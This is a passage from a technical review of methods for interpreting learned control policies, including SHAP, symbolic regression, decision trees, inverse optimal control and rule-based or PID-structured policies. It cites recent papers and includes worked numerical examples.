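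*ReShap* tested whether 50 people could follow a decision tree. Each participant received a tree and four states from Ms. Pac-Man, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The paper charts the answers, response times and ratings but gives no overall accuracy. Participants probably judged an older tree, which Qian and colleagues published in 2025, rather than the one in *ReShap*. The four questions match the older tree, with features 2, 4 and 12 and values in the thousands, while the worked example in *ReShap* uses features 7, 11 and 13 with values below 12. The study did not test SHAP plots, and people's trust in a tree is weak evidence that it matches the policy.

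SHAP values can also be used during training. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), SHAP values from a critic adjust the actor's updates. This shapes a new policy rather than analysing a finished one.

### Symbolic regression and decision trees

Ordinary regression finds the coefficients of a formula whose form the engineer has chosen. Symbolic regression also searches for the form by combining inputs, constants and operations such as multiplication and sine, as *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) explains. If it were fitted to the small policy's commands with tanh among the allowed operations, it could return $\tanh(2e + 0.5q)$ itself, but without tanh it could only approximate that formula.

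*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies symbolic regression to policies that control mobile radio networks. The method searches for a separate formula for each command because a joint search would involve too many combinations. For a continuous command, it fits only the mean. A separate module then enforces the limits that the commands must satisfy together, so formulas that fit each command well can still need correction when combined.

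An engineer who already has a conventional law can search for a correction to it. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) does this for a policy that decides how many shares to hold to offset the risk of an option. The standard answer is the Black-Scholes delta, $\Delta^{BS}$, and the recovered formula is

$$\hat\Delta = \operatorname{clip}\big(\Delta^{BS} + g,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Symbolic regression has to find only $g$, a function of the time to expiry, the expected volatility and the share price relative to the strike price. The actor was frozen, and each formula was tested on a year of data not used to fit it. The formulas often kept the policy's advantage over the standard answer but did not outperform the network on every measure. For a flight controller, the same approach would start from a known gain schedule.

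The formula that best fits individual commands may not be the best controller. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a similar problem for a model of a machine's motion. A formula with a complexity score of 30 fitted the individual rates of change best, but one with a score of 23 was more accurate over a whole simulated trajectory. This is a reason to keep several candidate formulas and choose between them with a closed-loop test.

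A decision tree suits a law that switches between modes. Ordinary trees return one constant per branch, so they can only approximate a smooth law in steps. Matching $u = 2e$ to within 0.1 for errors between −1 and 1 takes 20 branches. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) instead puts a formula at the end of each branch and finds the branches and formulas together. The original controller was a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by optimising a forecast of the machine's behaviour. On a chemical reactor, the tree controlled about as well as the original and had a smaller prediction error than existing interpretable models.

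### The cost a controller seems to minimise

Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, look for the trade-off behind a controller's commands. They assume that the controller behaves as if it were minimising

$$\sum_k x_k^\top Q\, x_k + u_k^\top R\, u_k$$

where $x$ is the deviation from the target state, $Q$ contains the weights on deviations and $R$ the weights on control effort. The method records closed-loop trajectories near one operating point, estimates a linear model of the machine, and searches for the weights whose optimal controller best reproduces the trajectories. Multiplying $Q$ and $R$ by the same number changes nothing, so one of them needs a fixed scale.

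The model of the machine supplies what SHAP on the actor lacks. For the earlier one-state machine with $b = 1$ and an effort weight of 1, solving the formula for the best gain for $Q$ gives

$$Q = k^2 - 2ak$$

This also shows a limit of the method. With $a = 1$, a gain $k$ of 1.5 stabilises the machine but gives $Q = -0.75$, which rewards deviation. No sensible cost of this form would produce that controller, but a search restricted to positive weights would still return the closest match.

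Porcari and colleagues tested the method on model predictive controllers, not on reinforcement learning, so that they could compare the recovered weights with known ones. In their first example, the true weights on the two states were 0.3 and 0.1, and the effort weights were 1. They recovered state weights of 0.265 and 0.112 for a controller with a ten-step horizon, but 0.014 and 0.041 for one with a five-step horizon, which reverses their order. The weights recovered from the five-step controller nevertheless reproduced its trajectories better than the true weights did. A controller with a short horizon behaves like one with a long horizon and different weights, so the recovered weights describe its behaviour but may differ from those its designer chose. The same could happen with van Zijl's controller, because its low discount factor also gives it a short effective horizon.

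The second example from Porcari and colleagues, a pendulum, shows that the weights also depend on the operating point. When they allowed only separate weights for angle and speed, they recovered 63.9 and 49.0 near the upright position but 29.1 and 19.6 near the horizontal. Adding a weight on the product of angle and speed matched the trajectories better, but it makes it harder to explain how much weight the controller gives to each variable.

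### Controllers that are readable by design

An engineer who has not yet trained the network can avoid much of the work of recovering a law by training a policy made of readable rules instead. Such policies matched or outperformed DQN, A2C and PPO in seven classic environments in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

For continuous control, a network can set the gains of a conventional law. In *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (Chivkula, Loya and colleagues, 2026), a network controls a 25-centimetre swimming robot through two PID loops, one for heading and one for speed. At each step, the network outputs six gains within fixed limits, such as 0 to 1 for the proportional gain on heading.

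In simulation, the proportional and integral gains for steering rose in tight curves and the derivative gain fell slightly, which leaves the robot freer to turn. The changes were small, so running the robot with the gains fixed at their averages would be an obvious comparison. On a circular path, the gains jumped after about 7.5 seconds because the measured heading error wrapped around from one end of its range to the other. An ordinary network would hide a fault like this in the steering command.

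The robot then swam paths shaped like the letters I, R, O and S in a pool at four speeds. Its root-mean-square distance from the path ranged from 1.1 to 12.2 centimetres and was usually larger at low speed. Chivkula and colleagues attribute the larger errors to cautious steering, since sharp corrections would disturb a slow robot's speed.

Only the PID law is readable, because a network with three hidden layers still sets the gains. The gain it outputs can also differ from the true local gain, since the network's inputs include the errors. If it set $K = 0.5 + 0.2e$, the output gain at $e = 1$ would be 0.7, but the command $Ke$ would change by 0.9 per unit of error. Regression or SHAP on the six gains, with path curvature and speed as natural inputs, could recover the gain schedule.

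### Choosing a method by purpose

| Purpose | Start with | Then | Role of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a strange command | SHAP values at that state | Change the suspect input and rerun the actor | Main tool |
| Certification evidence | Derivatives across the operating range | Check the stability of the loop and test it with disturbances | Background only, since averages can hide an extreme gain |
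| Replacing the network | Regression, then symbolic regression or a tree if the residuals show a pattern | Open-loop and closed-loop tests on new missions | Showing which inputs interact |
| Learning a design rule | Gains in bands of the operating condition | Retrain from several random starts; use inverse optimal control for the trade-off between error and effort | Showing the shape of each input's effect |

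Derivatives at sampled points are not enough for certification, because they don't limit the gain between those points. If the actor uses tanh neurons, its weights give a limit that holds at every state, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. The limit for each input is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from that input to the command, adding the products and applying the output scaling. This limit may be far above the gains in ordinary flight, but it also covers states that no recording contains.
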